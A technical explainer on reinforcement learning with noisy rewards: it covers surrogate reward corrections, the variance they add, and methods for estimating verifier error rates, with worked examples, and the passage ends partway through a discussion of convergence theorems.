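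Training on noisy rewards is equivalent to training on true rewards with a KL penalty coefficient of β/J instead of β. The penalty is effectively 43% stronger at J = 0.7 and twice as strong at J = 0.5. Cai and colleagues also note that multiplying the reward by a constant changes its balance with the KL penalty.

The correction matters for the final accuracy only when the penalty is strong (large β). For rewards of 0 and 1, the best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β) with clean rewards and by e^(J/β) with noisy ones. If the reference model is right 20% of the time and β is 0.5, the best policy is right 65% of the time with clean rewards but only 50% with the example verifier. If β is 0.05, both figures exceed 99.99%.

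Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. Their model predicts that accuracy approaches 100% whenever J is positive, provided that training includes no penalty. Adding a penalty makes the predicted accuracy settle at a level that depends on J, so noise changes the final accuracy as well as the speed of learning. Surrogate rewards alone would not prevent this, because GRPO's group normalisation cancels the correction.

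### Error rates that differ between states or prompts

If error rates differ between states, the reward is shifted and rescaled differently in each state. An agent that can influence which states it visits may then prefer those where the errors are more favourable.

The earlier verifier has J = 0.7 on easy questions, J = 0.4 on hard ones and a 10% false positive rate on both. Suppose an agent can choose which kind to attempt, and gets 60% of hard questions right but only 40% of easy ones. Its average observed reward is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.34 on hard questions and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.38 on easy ones, so training on the uncorrected rewards teaches it to choose easy questions.

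A single correction based on average error rates does not fix this, because with two reward levels it only shifts and rescales the rewards, so it cannot change the order of two averages. Correcting with the average J of 0.55 gives 0.44 for hard questions and 0.51 for easy ones. Using a separate matrix for each type of question gives the true values of 0.6 and 0.4.

A language model in training usually does not choose its prompts, so if J is positive for every prompt, the noise does not change which response is best for each one. A model that could learn the best response to every prompt would not need the correction. But a real model may have to give up some accuracy on one kind of question to improve on another. With this verifier, an extra correct answer raises the average observed reward by 0.7 on an easy question but only 0.4 on a hard one, so uncorrected training favours easy questions.

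## Why does the variance blow up as the noise approaches chance?

With two reward levels of 0 and 1, the surrogate rewards lie 1/J apart, so they move further from the true rewards as J approaches 0. If a verifier flips 49% of its verdicts on both right and wrong answers, J is 0.02. An accepted answer then earns 25.5 and a rejected one earns −24.5. Correct answers still average 1 and wrong ones 0, but the agent needs tens of thousands of verdicts to tell those averages apart, mostly because verdicts so close to chance carry little information however the agent uses them.

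### The added variance with two reward levels

Take only the correct answers. The verifier accepts each one with probability 1 − ρ1, so the observed reward has a variance of ρ1(1 − ρ1). The surrogate subtracts ρ0, which doesn't affect the variance, and divides by J, which divides the variance by J². The same argument works for wrong answers:

added variance when the true reward is 1: ρ1(1 − ρ1) / J²

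added variance when the true reward is 0: ρ0(1 − ρ0) / J²

For the example verifier (ρ0 = 0.1, ρ1 = 0.2), these variances are 0.33 and 0.18. For reward levels other than 0 and 1, both are multiplied by the square of the difference between the levels.

The table covers the case where both error rates are equal. The fourth column gives the number of verdicts needed to bring the standard error of the average surrogate down to 0.1, if the verdicts are all on correct answers or all on wrong ones.

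| Flip rate | J | Added variance | Verdicts for a standard error of 0.1 | Total variance relative to clean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 14 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 131 | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 6 | 600 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 25 | 2,475 | 100 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 625 | 62,475 | 2,500 |

The last column is for an agent that is right half the time. Its rewards have a variance of 0.25 even with a perfect verifier, and equal flip rates raise this to 0.25/J². Estimating its success rate equally well therefore takes 1/J² times as many samples. With the example verifier, the total variance is 0.51, about twice the clean value.

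The inflation is larger when success is rare. If the agent is right only 5% of the time, the example verifier raises the variance from 0.048 to 0.238, a factor of five. Out of 100 answers, it accepts about 4 correct ones and 9 or 10 wrong ones.

A known flip rate of 0.7 adds the same variance as one of 0.3. J is −0.4 instead of 0.4, but the variance formula squares it, and the product 0.7 × 0.3 is the same in both cases. The two surrogates swap, so a rejected answer gets 1.75 and an accepted one gets −0.75. In the Pong experiments of Wang and colleagues, the added variance on a won or lost point falls from 24 to 0.56 as the stated symmetric noise level rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

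This holds only if both error rates pass chance together. In their CartPole task the noise turns +1 into −1 but never the reverse, so J falls steadily towards 0 as the noise increases and never becomes negative. The added variance there is 1.7 when 30% of rewards change and 9.3 when 70% do.

### How tight is the determinant bound?

Theorem 3 of Wang and colleagues covers any number of reward levels. If the true rewards lie between 0 and R_max,

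Var(true reward) ≤ Var(surrogate) ≤ M² × R_max² / det(C)²

The proof of the left-hand inequality shows that the two variances differ by exactly the average of the surrogate's variance at each true level, weighted by how often that level occurs, which can't be negative. The right-hand inequality is cruder and comes from squaring the earlier limit on the size of any surrogate, M × R_max / det(C).

With rewards of 0 and 1, the theorem's bound on the variance is 4/J². The surrogate takes two values 1/J apart, and a quantity that takes two values a distance d apart has a variance of at most d²/4, so the surrogate's variance is at most 1/(4J²). The theorem's bound is therefore at least 16 times too high, but it correctly grows in proportion to 1/J² as J shrinks.

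With more levels, it can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Suppose a sensor has 17 reward levels and misreads 30% of rewards, spreading the errors evenly over the other levels. These errors only shift the average rewards and rescale them by a factor of 0.68, and the correction divides by that factor. If all levels are equally common, the correction multiplies the variance by 1/0.68², or about 2.2.

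The determinant is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix scales different patterns of reward. Here one eigenvalue is 1, because a reward that is the same at every level is unchanged, and the other sixteen are all about 0.68. The determinant is therefore about 0.0022, and 1/det(C)² is about 216,000. For rewards of 0 to 16, Theorem 3 allows a variance of 16 billion, while the actual variance is 52. With 100 levels and the same 30% error rate, 1/det(C)² has 32 digits, but the variance still only doubles.

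The determinant can also misrank sensors by how much variance the correction adds. Suppose one sensor misreads each of the rewards 0, 1 and 2 a third of the time, with the errors spread evenly, and another reads 2 perfectly but swaps 0 and 1 37% of the time. Their determinants are 0.25 and 0.26, so the second sensor looks better. But if the three rewards are equally common, correcting its readings adds an average variance of 2.3, against 2.0 for the first.

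*A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) offers a better measure, a norm of the inverse matrix, which it uses to bound the harm from corruption. For C⁻¹, this norm is the largest row sum of absolute values. No surrogate can exceed the norm times the largest true reward. The norm is 1.88 for the 17-level sensor, which limits the variance to about 905, still well above 52 but usable. For two levels, an earlier paper by van Rooyen and Williamson gives the norm as (1 + |ρ0 − ρ1|)/|J|, which is 1.57 for the example verifier, compared with 2.86 for Wang and colleagues' factor M/det(C).

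Theorem 3 therefore guarantees that the variance is finite, but it is a poor guide to how much data an agent needs. The same determinant appears in Wang and colleagues' sample-complexity theorem.

### Lost information and the choice of estimator

Dividing by J enlarges the verifier's noise and the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers by the same factor. Suppose an agent has to tell which of two policies is better, when one is right 50% of the time and the other 60%. With a perfect verifier, it needs about 200 answers from each policy before the difference equals two standard errors. With a flip rate of 0.4, the observed success rates are 50% and 52%, and it needs about 5,000. Surrogate rewards restore the difference to 10 percentage points, but their standard deviation is five times that of the raw verdicts, so the agent still needs about 5,000.

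Any method that uses the same verdicts needs about 1/J² times as many of them as it would without noise. Statisticians measure the evidence in an observation by the logarithm of how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under another. For two success rates near one half that differ by d, each verdict provides about 2d² units of evidence on average. The noise multiplies d by J, so it multiplies the evidence per verdict by J².

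Van Rooyen and Williamson prove a more general but weaker limit for learning from noisy labels. They measure a corruption by its clarity, the largest fraction of the difference between two distributions that survives it. With two reward levels, the clarity is |J|, and their result implies that any algorithm needs at least 1/|J| times as much data with noise as without it. At a flip rate of 0.4, this minimum is a factor of 5, but comparing the two policies takes 25 times as much data as it would without noise.

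The paper does not establish whether its upper or lower bounds are responsible for the gap between them in general. For classification errors under symmetric noise, the upper and lower bounds grow by factors within about 3% of each other up to a flip rate of 0.2. The paper's formula gives a ratio of 3.6 at a flip rate of 0.49, so the gap is widest near chance.

When there are more possible readings than true levels, as with the earlier verifier that can abstain, different unbiased sets of surrogates add different amounts of variance. If the agent is right half the time, counting abstentions as rejections adds an average variance of 0.42, and the pseudo-inverse adds 0.32. The least that any unbiased set based on a single verdict can add is 0.31, with surrogates of −0.33, 0.5 and 1.33.

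Since information is the main constraint, buying a better verifier can be worthwhile. Van Rooyen and Williamson suggest choosing the data source for which the price times the square of the largest corrected loss is lowest. By the simpler 1/J² rule, one verdict at J = 0.9 is worth about 3.2 verdicts at J = 0.5. The advantage grows if generating answers is expensive, because a better verifier needs fewer of them.

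### Mixing raw and surrogate rewards

Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the variance by training on a weighted average of the raw and surrogate rewards. In the main text of their paper, the weight η multiplies the raw reward, but in the algorithms it multiplies the surrogate. The experiments set η to 1, which means full correction under the algorithms' definition but no correction under the main text's.

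Mixing the corrected reward with the raw one brings back some of the bias. At a flip rate of 0.4, an equal mixture reduces the added variance from 6 to 2.2, but wrong answers then receive an average reward of 0.2 instead of 0, and correct ones 0.8 instead of 1.

Accepting bias can make sense when data are scarce. Suppose we estimate the true reward of one answer from n independent verdicts at this flip rate. The average raw reward has an expected squared error of 0.16 + 0.24/n, where the 0.16 comes from bias and does not shrink as n grows. The average surrogate reward has an expected squared error of 6/n. The raw average is therefore more accurate than the surrogate average with fewer than 36 verdicts and less accurate with more than 36.

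With two reward levels, mixing does not help decide which of two answers is better. It shrinks the standard deviation and the difference between the answers' average rewards by the same factor, much as a lower learning rate would.

Mixing can even do harm where the correction matters most. In CartPole with 70% of rewards changed, balancing the pole earns an average of 1 per step with surrogate rewards and 0.3 with an equal mixture. The variance falls from 9.3 to 3.9, but the average falls by a larger proportion. The agent has to learn that this average is above zero, since otherwise dropping the pole would seem better. The average takes about 37 steps to reach two standard errors above zero with surrogates, and about 175 with the mixture.

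### Averaging and predicting rewards

An agent that meets the same situation repeatedly can average the surrogate rewards it gets there. The average of N independent surrogates is still unbiased, and its added variance is 1/N that of a single surrogate.

Romoff and colleagues studied what happens when an agent that learns values replaces each reward with an average of N samples. Each update uses the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so averaging reduces the reward's contribution to the variance but not the next state's. The total variance must fall if the reward depends only on the state and action. It could rise if high rewards tended to precede low-value states, but they expect this to be unusual. In their simulated robot tasks, where a neural network predicted the reward, the measured variance of the updates fell by an average of 60% under Gaussian noise and 77% when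 random values replaced some of the rewards.

Their Atari results show that variance can do serious damage even without bias. In Breakout, adding zero-mean Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to the rewards cut the standard algorithm's score from 252 to 7. Using predicted rewards under the same noise gave a score of 210. In Pong, the noise reduced the score almost to that of random play, and predicting the rewards did not help. For comparison, surrogates for 0 and 1 rewards at a flip rate of 0.1 have a standard deviation of 0.375 around the true reward.

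Predicting the reward helps less reliably when noise deletes rewards. Romoff and colleagues randomly replaced rewards with 0, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is equivalent to a verifier whose only errors are false negatives. Averaged over the four robot tasks, predicting the reward changed performance by 0% when 60% of rewards were missing, −5% at 70%, +4% at 80%, +59% at 90% and +105% at 95%. They suspect that the predictor does poorly because so few of its training examples have a non-zero reward.

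Wang and colleagues tested surrogate rewards combined with averaging. They ran five learning algorithms on CartPole, estimated the confusion matrix during training, and averaged over sequences of 100 rewards. The table gives the mean score of the five algorithms, out of a maximum of 200.

| Share of rewards changed | Averaging only | Surrogates only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 162 | 168 | 169 |
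| 30% | 139 | 158 | 158 |
| 70% | 26 | 162 | 166 |

At 70% noise, averaging alone fails, as expected when the average observed reward is −0.4. Adding averaging to surrogate rewards improved the score in 11 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and noise level. The largest gain was for Q-learning at 70% noise, from 172 to 182. With only three runs per combination, most gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. Removing the bias improved scores much more than reducing the variance afterwards.

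Averaging needs repeated, independent observations of the same situation, which may not exist. A language model rarely writes the same long solution twice, and a rule-based verifier gives the same verdict each time it checks the same solution. A neural network that predicts rewards can generalise from similar situations instead. Chen and colleagues stress this advantage over surrogates, but any error in the network's predictions becomes a new bias in the reward.

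### Baselines and a floor under J

Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline, such as the agent's average reward, before each update. This doesn't bias the update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled action. It removes the variance that comes from the overall level of the rewards, which is a large share when the rewards are clean. For an agent that is right half the time, subtracting the average halves the mean squared reward, from 0.5 to 0.25. With surrogate rewards at a flip rate of 0.4, the same step only reduces the mean square from 6.5 to 6.25. A baseline is still worth using, but it can't remove the variance caused by the verifier's noise.

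Cai and colleagues warn that a small J in the denominator of the surrogate formula can make training unstable. One remedy is to set a minimum for the denominator. Suppose the flip rate is 0.45, so J is 0.1, and the minimum is 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 instead of 0.1 cuts the added variance from 25 to 6.2. Wrong answers still average 0, but correct ones average 0.5 instead of 1. Because every corrected reward is halved, the change is equivalent to halving the learning rate in one-step tasks, but it also makes correct answers worth less relative to any KL or length penalty.

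A floor on J is most useful when J is estimated. If the true J is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.02, the surrogate rewards are 50 apart instead of 10. A floor of 0.2 would put them 5 apart.

Cai and colleagues' experiments also suggest that it is safer to overestimate J than to underestimate it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model with true error rates of ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2 but used the wrong rates in the correction. Performance held up when the rates were too low and fell when they were too high. They attribute the fall to dividing by a smaller J. However, overestimating ρ1 by 0.1 only multiplies every surrogate by 0.7/0.6, an increase of 17%. Raising the learning rate by 17% should have much the same effect, so the problem may be the size of the updates rather than a loss of information. Their forward correction avoids dividing by J, but its average update is only J times as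 large.

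## How is the confusion matrix estimated from collected rewards?

Designers rarely know the error rates in advance. Wang and colleagues estimate them during training from the noisy rewards alone, treating the most common reward in each situation as the true one. This works only if the agent meets the same situation many times, the true reward never varies within a situation, and the noise is mild enough that the true reward still appears most often. Language models rarely repeat a response, so researchers who train them use a second verifier or labelled answers instead.

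### Majority voting, step by step

The agent starts with the identity matrix, so at first it trains on the raw rewards. At each step it then does the following:

1. It adds the observed reward to a list kept for the current state and action.
2. Once it has collected a minimum number of rewards, it takes the commonest value in each list as the true reward there, breaking ties at random.
3. It groups the lists by the level that won the vote. For the lists that voted for level i, the share of rewards equal to j becomes the estimate of cᵢⱼ.
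4. It inverts the estimated matrix and trains on the resulting surrogate reward.

Suppose the agent has collected ten rewards for each of three state-action pairs. The first pair has two 0s and eight 1s, the second has three 0s and seven 1s, and the third has nine 0s and one 1. The majority vote takes the true reward to be 1 for the first two pairs and 0 for the third. Five of the 20 rewards for the first two pairs are 0s, so the estimate of ρ1 is 5/20 = 0.25. One of the ten rewards for the third pair is a 1, so the estimate of ρ0 is 1/10 = 0.1. The agent repeats the vote and the count as new rewards arrive.

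Wang and colleagues give two versions of the minimum sample requirement. The sketch in their main text requires enough rewards for every state-action pair, while the full algorithm in the appendix only checks the total across all pairs. The full algorithm can therefore include rarely visited pairs, which pull the estimated error rates towards zero because a pair's only reward always matches its majority vote.

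Each list also has a maximum length, so old rewards drop out and the estimate can follow changes in the noise. Wang and colleagues tested this in a small task where the reward is 1 for reaching one particular state and 0 elsewhere. They changed the error rates three times in 70,000 steps, keeping them between 0.1 and 0.3, and report that the algorithm adjusted its estimate after each change.

### Grouping similar states

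In control tasks the state is continuous, so the agent almost never sees the same state twice. Wang and colleagues therefore divide CartPole's states into 8 × 10 = 80 cells and keep a list of rewards for each cell and action. CartPole has two actions, so there are 160 lists, and a run of 10,000 steps adds about 60 rewards to each on average.

Dividing the cosine of Pendulum's angle into 20 bins, the sine into 20 and the speed of rotation into 40 gives 16,000 cells. The agent can't reach most of them, because the squares of the sine and cosine must sum to 1. Only 68 of the 400 combinations of sine and cosine bins are possible, which leaves 2,720 cells. A run of 150,000 steps gives an average of about 55 rewards per reachable cell, if they aren't also divided by action.

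When the true reward varies within a coarse cell, the estimator counts that variation as noise. The standard Pendulum reward falls with the square of the angle and the square of the speed. When the pendulum swings fast near its lowest point, the reward can vary within a cell by more than 1, which is a full reward level. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found the estimate "highly robust" to the size of the cells. The problem does not arise in CartPole because every step has a true reward of +1.

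For Atari games, where the state is an image, the estimator treats 32 adjacent frames as a single state. It keeps the rewards of the latest 1,000 such states and re-estimates the matrix every 100 steps. This assumes that the true reward is the same throughout the 32 frames, but in many games points are rare and each arrives in a single frame. The majority vote is then 0, and the estimator counts a real point as a false positive.

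Rare rewards also leave little data on the other row of the matrix. Suppose every recent true reward is 0 and the sensor flips 30% of readings in both directions. About 1% of the 32-frame groups will vote for 1 by chance, and on average 47% of the readings in those groups are 0s. The estimate of ρ1 comes entirely from these mistaken votes, so it is about 0.47 instead of 0.3. The estimate of ρ0 is almost exactly right, but the error in ρ1 makes the estimated J 0.23 instead of 0.4. When the agent scores a point, its surrogate reward then averages about 1.8 instead of 1.

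### Why the true reward must be deterministic

Pressing a button might give a reading of 1 on 80% of attempts and 0 on the rest. The true reward could always be 1, with a sensor that misses it 20% of the time, or the sensor could be perfect and the true reward could be 1 on only 80% of attempts. The readings would be the same in both cases, but the average true reward would be 1 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The estimator therefore needs the true reward to be fixed for each state and action.

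Using the estimator elsewhere can make good data worse. Suppose an agent with a perfect sensor can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The gamble is better, with an average of 1.2. But its most common result is 0, so the estimator treats 0 as the true reward and assumes that the sensor misreads it as 3 40% of the time. Since 3 is not the most common reward in any list, the row for a true reward of 3 keeps its initial values. The surrogate for an observed 3 is then 3, and the surrogate for an observed 0 is −2. This gives the gamble an average of 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 3 = 0, so the agent chooses the sure reward.

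Random transitions can cause the same problem. If an action sometimes leads to a good state and sometimes to a bad one, and the reward depends on which state follows, the rewards in a single list vary even without noise. Storing the next state along with the state and action would solve this, but it would split the rewards into more lists with fewer rewards in each.

### The bias from short lists

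Suppose each list has three rewards, both flip rates are 0.3, and half of the lists have a true reward of 1. The vote is wrong when two or three of the readings flip:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The estimator also undercounts errors when the majority vote is wrong. If two readings out of three flip, it treats the two false readings as true and counts only one error. A list therefore contributes one error when its readings disagree and none when they agree. The readings in a list disagree with probability 0.63, so the estimated flip rate averages 0.63/3 = 0.21.

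Longer lists reduce the bias, but slowly when the noise is close to chance:

| Rewards per list | Wrong votes, flip rate 0.3 | Estimated rate | Wrong votes, flip rate 0.45 | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0 | 45% | 0 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 0.21 | 42.5% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 16.3% | 0.25 | 40.7% | 0.31 |
| 11 | 7.8% | 0.29 | 36.7% | 0.37 |
| 25 | 1.7% | 0.30 | 30.6% | 0.41 |

Adding more lists of the same length doesn't reduce the bias, because it is the same in each one. With three rewards per list and a flip rate of 0.3, the estimated J is 0.58 instead of 0.4, so the correction is too weak. After correction, true rewards of 1 average 0.84 and true rewards of 0 average 0.16.

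The vote itself causes this error. With three readings and equal flip rates of p, the vote's estimate averages exactly p(1 − p). A designer who sees 0.21 can solve p(1 − p) = 0.21 to get p = 0.3, but p = 0.7 is also a solution, and the readings can't show which is right.

### Why voting fails above one half

If a sensor flips 70% of rewards, the most common reading is usually wrong. With long lists, the estimator swaps true rewards of 0 and 1 in every list and estimates a flip rate of 0.3. The surrogates are then 1.75 for an observed 1 and −0.75 for an observed 0. The average surrogate is 0.3 × 1.75 + 0.7 × (−0.75) = 0 for a true reward of 1, and 1 for a true reward of 0. The correction therefore reverses the agent's goal, and collecting more data only makes the reversal more exact.

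A flip rate of 0.7 looks the same as a flip rate of 0.3 with the true rewards swapped, which is the ambiguity that Everitt and colleagues describe. Majority voting selects between these two cases on the assumption that the most common observed reward level is the true one.

With more than two reward levels, voting can still find the true level when over half of the readings are wrong, as long as the errors are spread out. If a 17-level sensor misreads 70% of rewards and spreads the errors evenly, the true level still appears 30% of the time and each wrong level only about 4%. If the sensor always misreads a level as the same wrong level, that wrong level appears 70% of the time and wins the vote. Wang and colleagues used this second kind of noise when they tested the algorithm DDPG on Pendulum, and their score table has a dash instead of a score for DDPG with an estimated matrix at a noise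 level of 0.7.

CartPole is harder to explain. At a noise level of 0.7, the agent observes −1 on 70% of steps, although the true reward is always +1. When the lists are long, every vote goes to −1. The estimated row for −1 is then (0.7, 0.3), and the row for +1 keeps its initial values of 0 and 1. The surrogates are +1 for an observed +1 and about −1.86 for an observed −1. They average −1 per step, so an agent trained on them should learn to drop the pole as soon as it can.

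Shorter lists would not make the method work. Inverting the estimated matrix makes the average surrogate over the stored rewards equal the average of the voted rewards. With random noise at 0.7, the voted reward is +1 at most 30% of the time on average, so the surrogates should average −0.4 or less. Yet Wang and colleagues report near-normal scores with an estimated matrix at that noise level, and they plot estimated error rates that follow the true ones from 0.1 to 0.9.

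The CartPole results at an error rate of 0.7 are not good evidence that majority voting works above one half, because the program may estimate the error rate another way. The only true reward in CartPole is +1, so the program could take the share of −1 readings as the error rate, which works at any noise level. The README for the released code, *RL with Perturbed Rewards*, labels the surrogate rewards in its CartPole example as estimated but does not describe the voting rule. The example command includes the true error rate, but the program needs that number anyway to corrupt the rewards, so its presence doesn't show that the correction uses it.

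### Joint estimation from several raters

Wang and colleagues compare their procedure to methods for combining the answers of several fallible people. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene described in 1979 for clinicians assessing the same patients, estimates the true answers and each rater's confusion matrix together. It starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps. One step uses the current matrices to compute the probability of each possible true answer for each case. The other recomputes the matrices, weighting each case by those probabilities.

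The weights remove the bias of the hard vote. In the example with three readings per list, the hard vote gives an estimated flip rate of 0.21. At that rate, a list with two 1s and one 0 has a 79% chance of a true reward of 1, so it counts as 79% of a list with one error and 21% of a list with two. One round of this weighting raises the estimated flip rate to 0.26, and further rounds bring it to 0.3.

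With two reward levels and no further assumptions, estimating the error rates requires at least three raters. Three raters can produce eight patterns of verdicts, which provide seven independent frequencies. This matches the number of unknowns, which are two error rates per rater and the share of true 1s. Two raters provide only three independent frequencies for five unknowns. Even with three raters, swapping the true 0s and 1s gives a second solution that fits equally well, so the designer must still assume that the raters are mostly right.

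For language models, the raters could be three different verifiers. The method requires their errors to be independent given the true answer, which is doubtful if the same formatting causes errors in all three. Suppose each verifier is wrong on 20% of answers, but two of them always give the same verdict. The best fit then assigns those two an error rate of zero and the third an error rate of 32%.

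### A network in place of the lists

Chen and colleagues' distributional reward critic, a neural network trained to predict reward intervals, can replace the lists. It generalises between similar states, and because its input includes the next state as well as the state and action, it does not treat reward differences caused by random transitions as noise.

Rare rewards are a problem here too, because a network trained with the usual cross-entropy loss tends to assign unfamiliar states to the most common interval. Chen and colleagues multiply the loss on each sample by 1 + d/(n − 1), where n is the number of intervals and d is the distance between the predicted and observed intervals. With five intervals, an error of one interval gets a weight of 1.25 and an error of four gets a weight of 2. A rare high reward therefore influences the network more when the network's prediction was far too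 low.

When the designer doesn't know how many intervals the noise has, Chen and colleagues train several networks with different numbers of intervals and compare their losses. Using too few intervals merges different outcomes and makes them easier to predict. For example, outcomes with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80, which falls to 0.33 if the first two share an interval. Adding intervals beyond the right number creates empty ones and leaves the entropy unchanged. The loss therefore rises until the number is right and then levels off, and a vote across the networks determines where the rise ends.

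This approach removes the need for repeated visits and a known number of intervals, but it still treats the most likely observed reward as the true reward. If a sensor flips 70% of two-level rewards, a perfectly trained network will predict the wrong level everywhere.

### Rechecking rejected answers

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate of a rule-based maths verifier by appealing some of its rejections to a second verifier. At each training step, they send every rejected answer to TinyV, a small language-model verifier, with probability q = 0.1. Dividing the number of overturned rejections by q gives F, an estimate of the total number of false negatives. The estimated rate is then

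ρ1 = F / (F + number of accepted answers)

The full formula in the appendix also adds 0.00001 to the numerator and 0.00002 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In the main text, the denominator instead contains only the overturned answers. With q = 0.1, that version would always give about 10, which can't be a probability, so the appendix has the usable formula.

Cai and colleagues use 128 questions with 8 answers each in a training step, or 1,024 answers. If the rule-based verifier accepts 400 and rejects 624, TinyV rechecks about 62 of the rejected answers. If it overturns 10 of these, F is 100 and ρ1 is 100/500 = 0.2. With so few answers rechecked, the standard error is about 0.05. Cai and colleagues smooth the estimate by adding a tenth of each new value to nine tenths of the previous average, which reduces the standard error to about 0.01 if the true rate is steady.

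The formula assumes that every accepted answer is correct. If the rule-based verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, the formula estimates a true ρ1 of 0.2 as 0.18 when the model is right half the time, and as 0.11 when the model is right 10% of the time.

Errors by the second verifier can distort the estimate more. Suppose TinyV overturns all the mistaken rejections but also 10% of the justified ones. If the rule-based verifier has no false positives, a true ρ1 of 0.2 is then estimated as 0.27 when the model is right half the time. The estimate rises to 0.58 when the model is right 10% of the time, because there are more wrong answers for TinyV to approve by mistake.

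Cai and colleagues' training statistics suggest that this may have happened. In their run with the forward correction, TinyV rechecked 9.3% of all answers and overturned 27% of those. If the recheck probability was the default 10%, the rule-based verifier rejected about 93% of answers, and the appendix formula gives an average ρ1 of about 0.78. A similar run without the forward correction gives about 0.49. A rule-based verifier could be this poor, but if the true rate were 0.2, a TinyV that approved 26% of wrong answers would also produce an estimate of 0.78. Checking a sample of overturned answers by hand would show which explanation is right.

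This procedure estimates only ρ1, which is all the forward correction needs. The backward correction also needs ρ0, which Cai and colleagues suggest estimating with a labelled calibration set or a second verifier that checks both kinds of verdict.

### Measuring the rates on labelled answers

The most direct method is to run the verifier on answers whose correctness is already known and count its mistakes. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the flip rates of an existing reward model this way before applying their correction, and they derive an explicit bound on the sample size required. With labels, one can also tell whether J is positive or negative, which is impossible from noisy rewards alone.

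A few hundred labels are often enough. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, guarantees that 738 correct answers will put the estimate of ρ1 within 0.05 of the truth with 95% probability. More labels are needed as the verifier approaches chance, because the correction divides by J. For the example verifier with J = 0.7, estimating J to within 10% of its value, at two standard errors, takes about 200 correct and 200 wrong answers. If both error rates are 0.45, it takes about 20,000 of each. If the model is right only 5% of the time, collecting 200 correct answers means labelling about 4,000 responses.

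The counts also need the right denominators. The MATH-500 error rates that Gupta and Joshi list match counts in an appendix by Cai and colleagues. Among 500 responses, the rule-based verifier made 52 false negatives and no false positives, and the language-model verifier made 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. The published percentages divide these counts by all 500 responses, so they are not ρ0 and ρ1, and the values of J calculated from them earlier (0.90 and 0.50) are too high. If W of the responses were wrong, the language-model verifier's J was

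1 − 168/W − 81/(500 − W)

This is at most 0.04 for any value of W, so the verifier was at best barely better than chance on these responses.

Error rates measured on labelled answers can also go out of date, for example if the model later learns to write in a style that the verifier misjudges. Cai and colleagues' rechecks continue throughout training, so they can track such changes, but their accuracy depends on the second verifier. Periodically labelling a small batch of new answers would avoid that dependence but cost more.

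### Avoiding the estimate

Peer rewards offer a way to avoid estimating the rates altogether. The agent subtracts from each observed reward another observed reward, drawn at random from a different state and action. For rewards of 0 and 1, the first has an average of J × r + ρ0. The second has an average of J × m + ρ0, where m is the average true reward in the pool. The difference averages

J × (r − m)

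The false-positive rate cancels, so the agent doesn't need to know it. This leaves the true reward rescaled by J and shifted by a constant, so the method works when J is positive and a constant shift doesn't matter. The method doesn't restore the reward's original scale, which matters if the designer adds a length or KL penalty. The random draw also adds variance. Subtracting the average observed reward, the usual policy-gradient baseline, has the same effect without the extra variance.

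Peer rewards do not solve the problem of episodes with different lengths. In CartPole, every step has the same true reward, so r equals m and the difference averages to zero at any noise level, so the agent gains nothing by keeping the pole up.

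## Which convergence guarantees survive?

The convergence theorems of Wang and colleagues assume exact error rates, but designers usually have only estimates. With exact rates, tabular Q-learning converges to the same values on surrogate rewards as on true rewards. With estimated rates it still converges, but to slightly wrong values, and in some tasks a tiny error in the rates ruins the learned policy. Value-learning methods that use neural networks have no comparable guarantee even when rewards are clean.

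### Q-learning with a known matrix

Theorem 1 covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, where the agent updates a table of estimates Q(s, a) with surrogate rewards. The estimates converge with probability 1 to Q*, the optimal values for the true rewards, if the step sizes α for each state-action pair add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do. For the step sizes to add up to infinity, the agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often.

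The proof follows the error Δ, which is Q(s, a) minus Q*(s, a). Subtracting Q*(s, a) from both sides of the update rule gives

new Δ = (1 − α) × old Δ + α × F

F = surrogate reward + γ max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q*(s, a)

Each update therefore replaces a fraction α of the old error with F, the error of the fresh sample. Wang and colleagues then apply a lemma from the 1990s about random processes of this form. By this lemma, the error shrinks to zero if the average of F is at most γ times the largest error in the table and the variance of F grows no faster than the square of that largest error.

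The condition on the average holds because the surrogate reward is unbiased. Q*(s, a) is the average true reward plus γ times the average optimal value of the next state. When we average F, the surrogate reward cancels the true reward, leaving only γ times the average error in the next state's value, which is at most γ times the largest error in the table. If the surrogate averaged 0.1 too high everywhere, that 0.1 would also remain, and with γ = 0.99 the estimates would settle 10 too high.

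The variance condition holds because an invertible confusion matrix gives finitely many surrogate rewards, all finite. A large variance slows learning but doesn't change what the agent converges to.

Raw rewards also have bounded variance, so an uncorrected agent converges too, but to the optimal values for the average observed reward.

The lemma used in the proof requires γ below 1, although Wang and colleagues' definition of the problem allows γ = 1. It also requires the error to be drawn anew at every visit, because it uses the average of F given everything the agent has already seen. A rule-based verifier that rejects one particular correct answer will reject it every time. The surrogate for that answer is then always −0.14, so the answer's table entry converges to −0.14 instead of 1, even if the surrogates are right on average across many different answers.

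### How many samples?

Theorem 2 bounds the amount of data needed. It assumes a generative model, which is a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a reward and a next state. Because the agent can sample any state directly, the theorem does not address exploration.

The algorithm, phased Q-learning, starts from values of zero and works backwards for T rounds. In each round it queries the simulator m times for every state-action pair, counts how often each next state follows, and recomputes the values. With |S| states and |A| actions, Wang and colleagues give the total number of queries as at most of order

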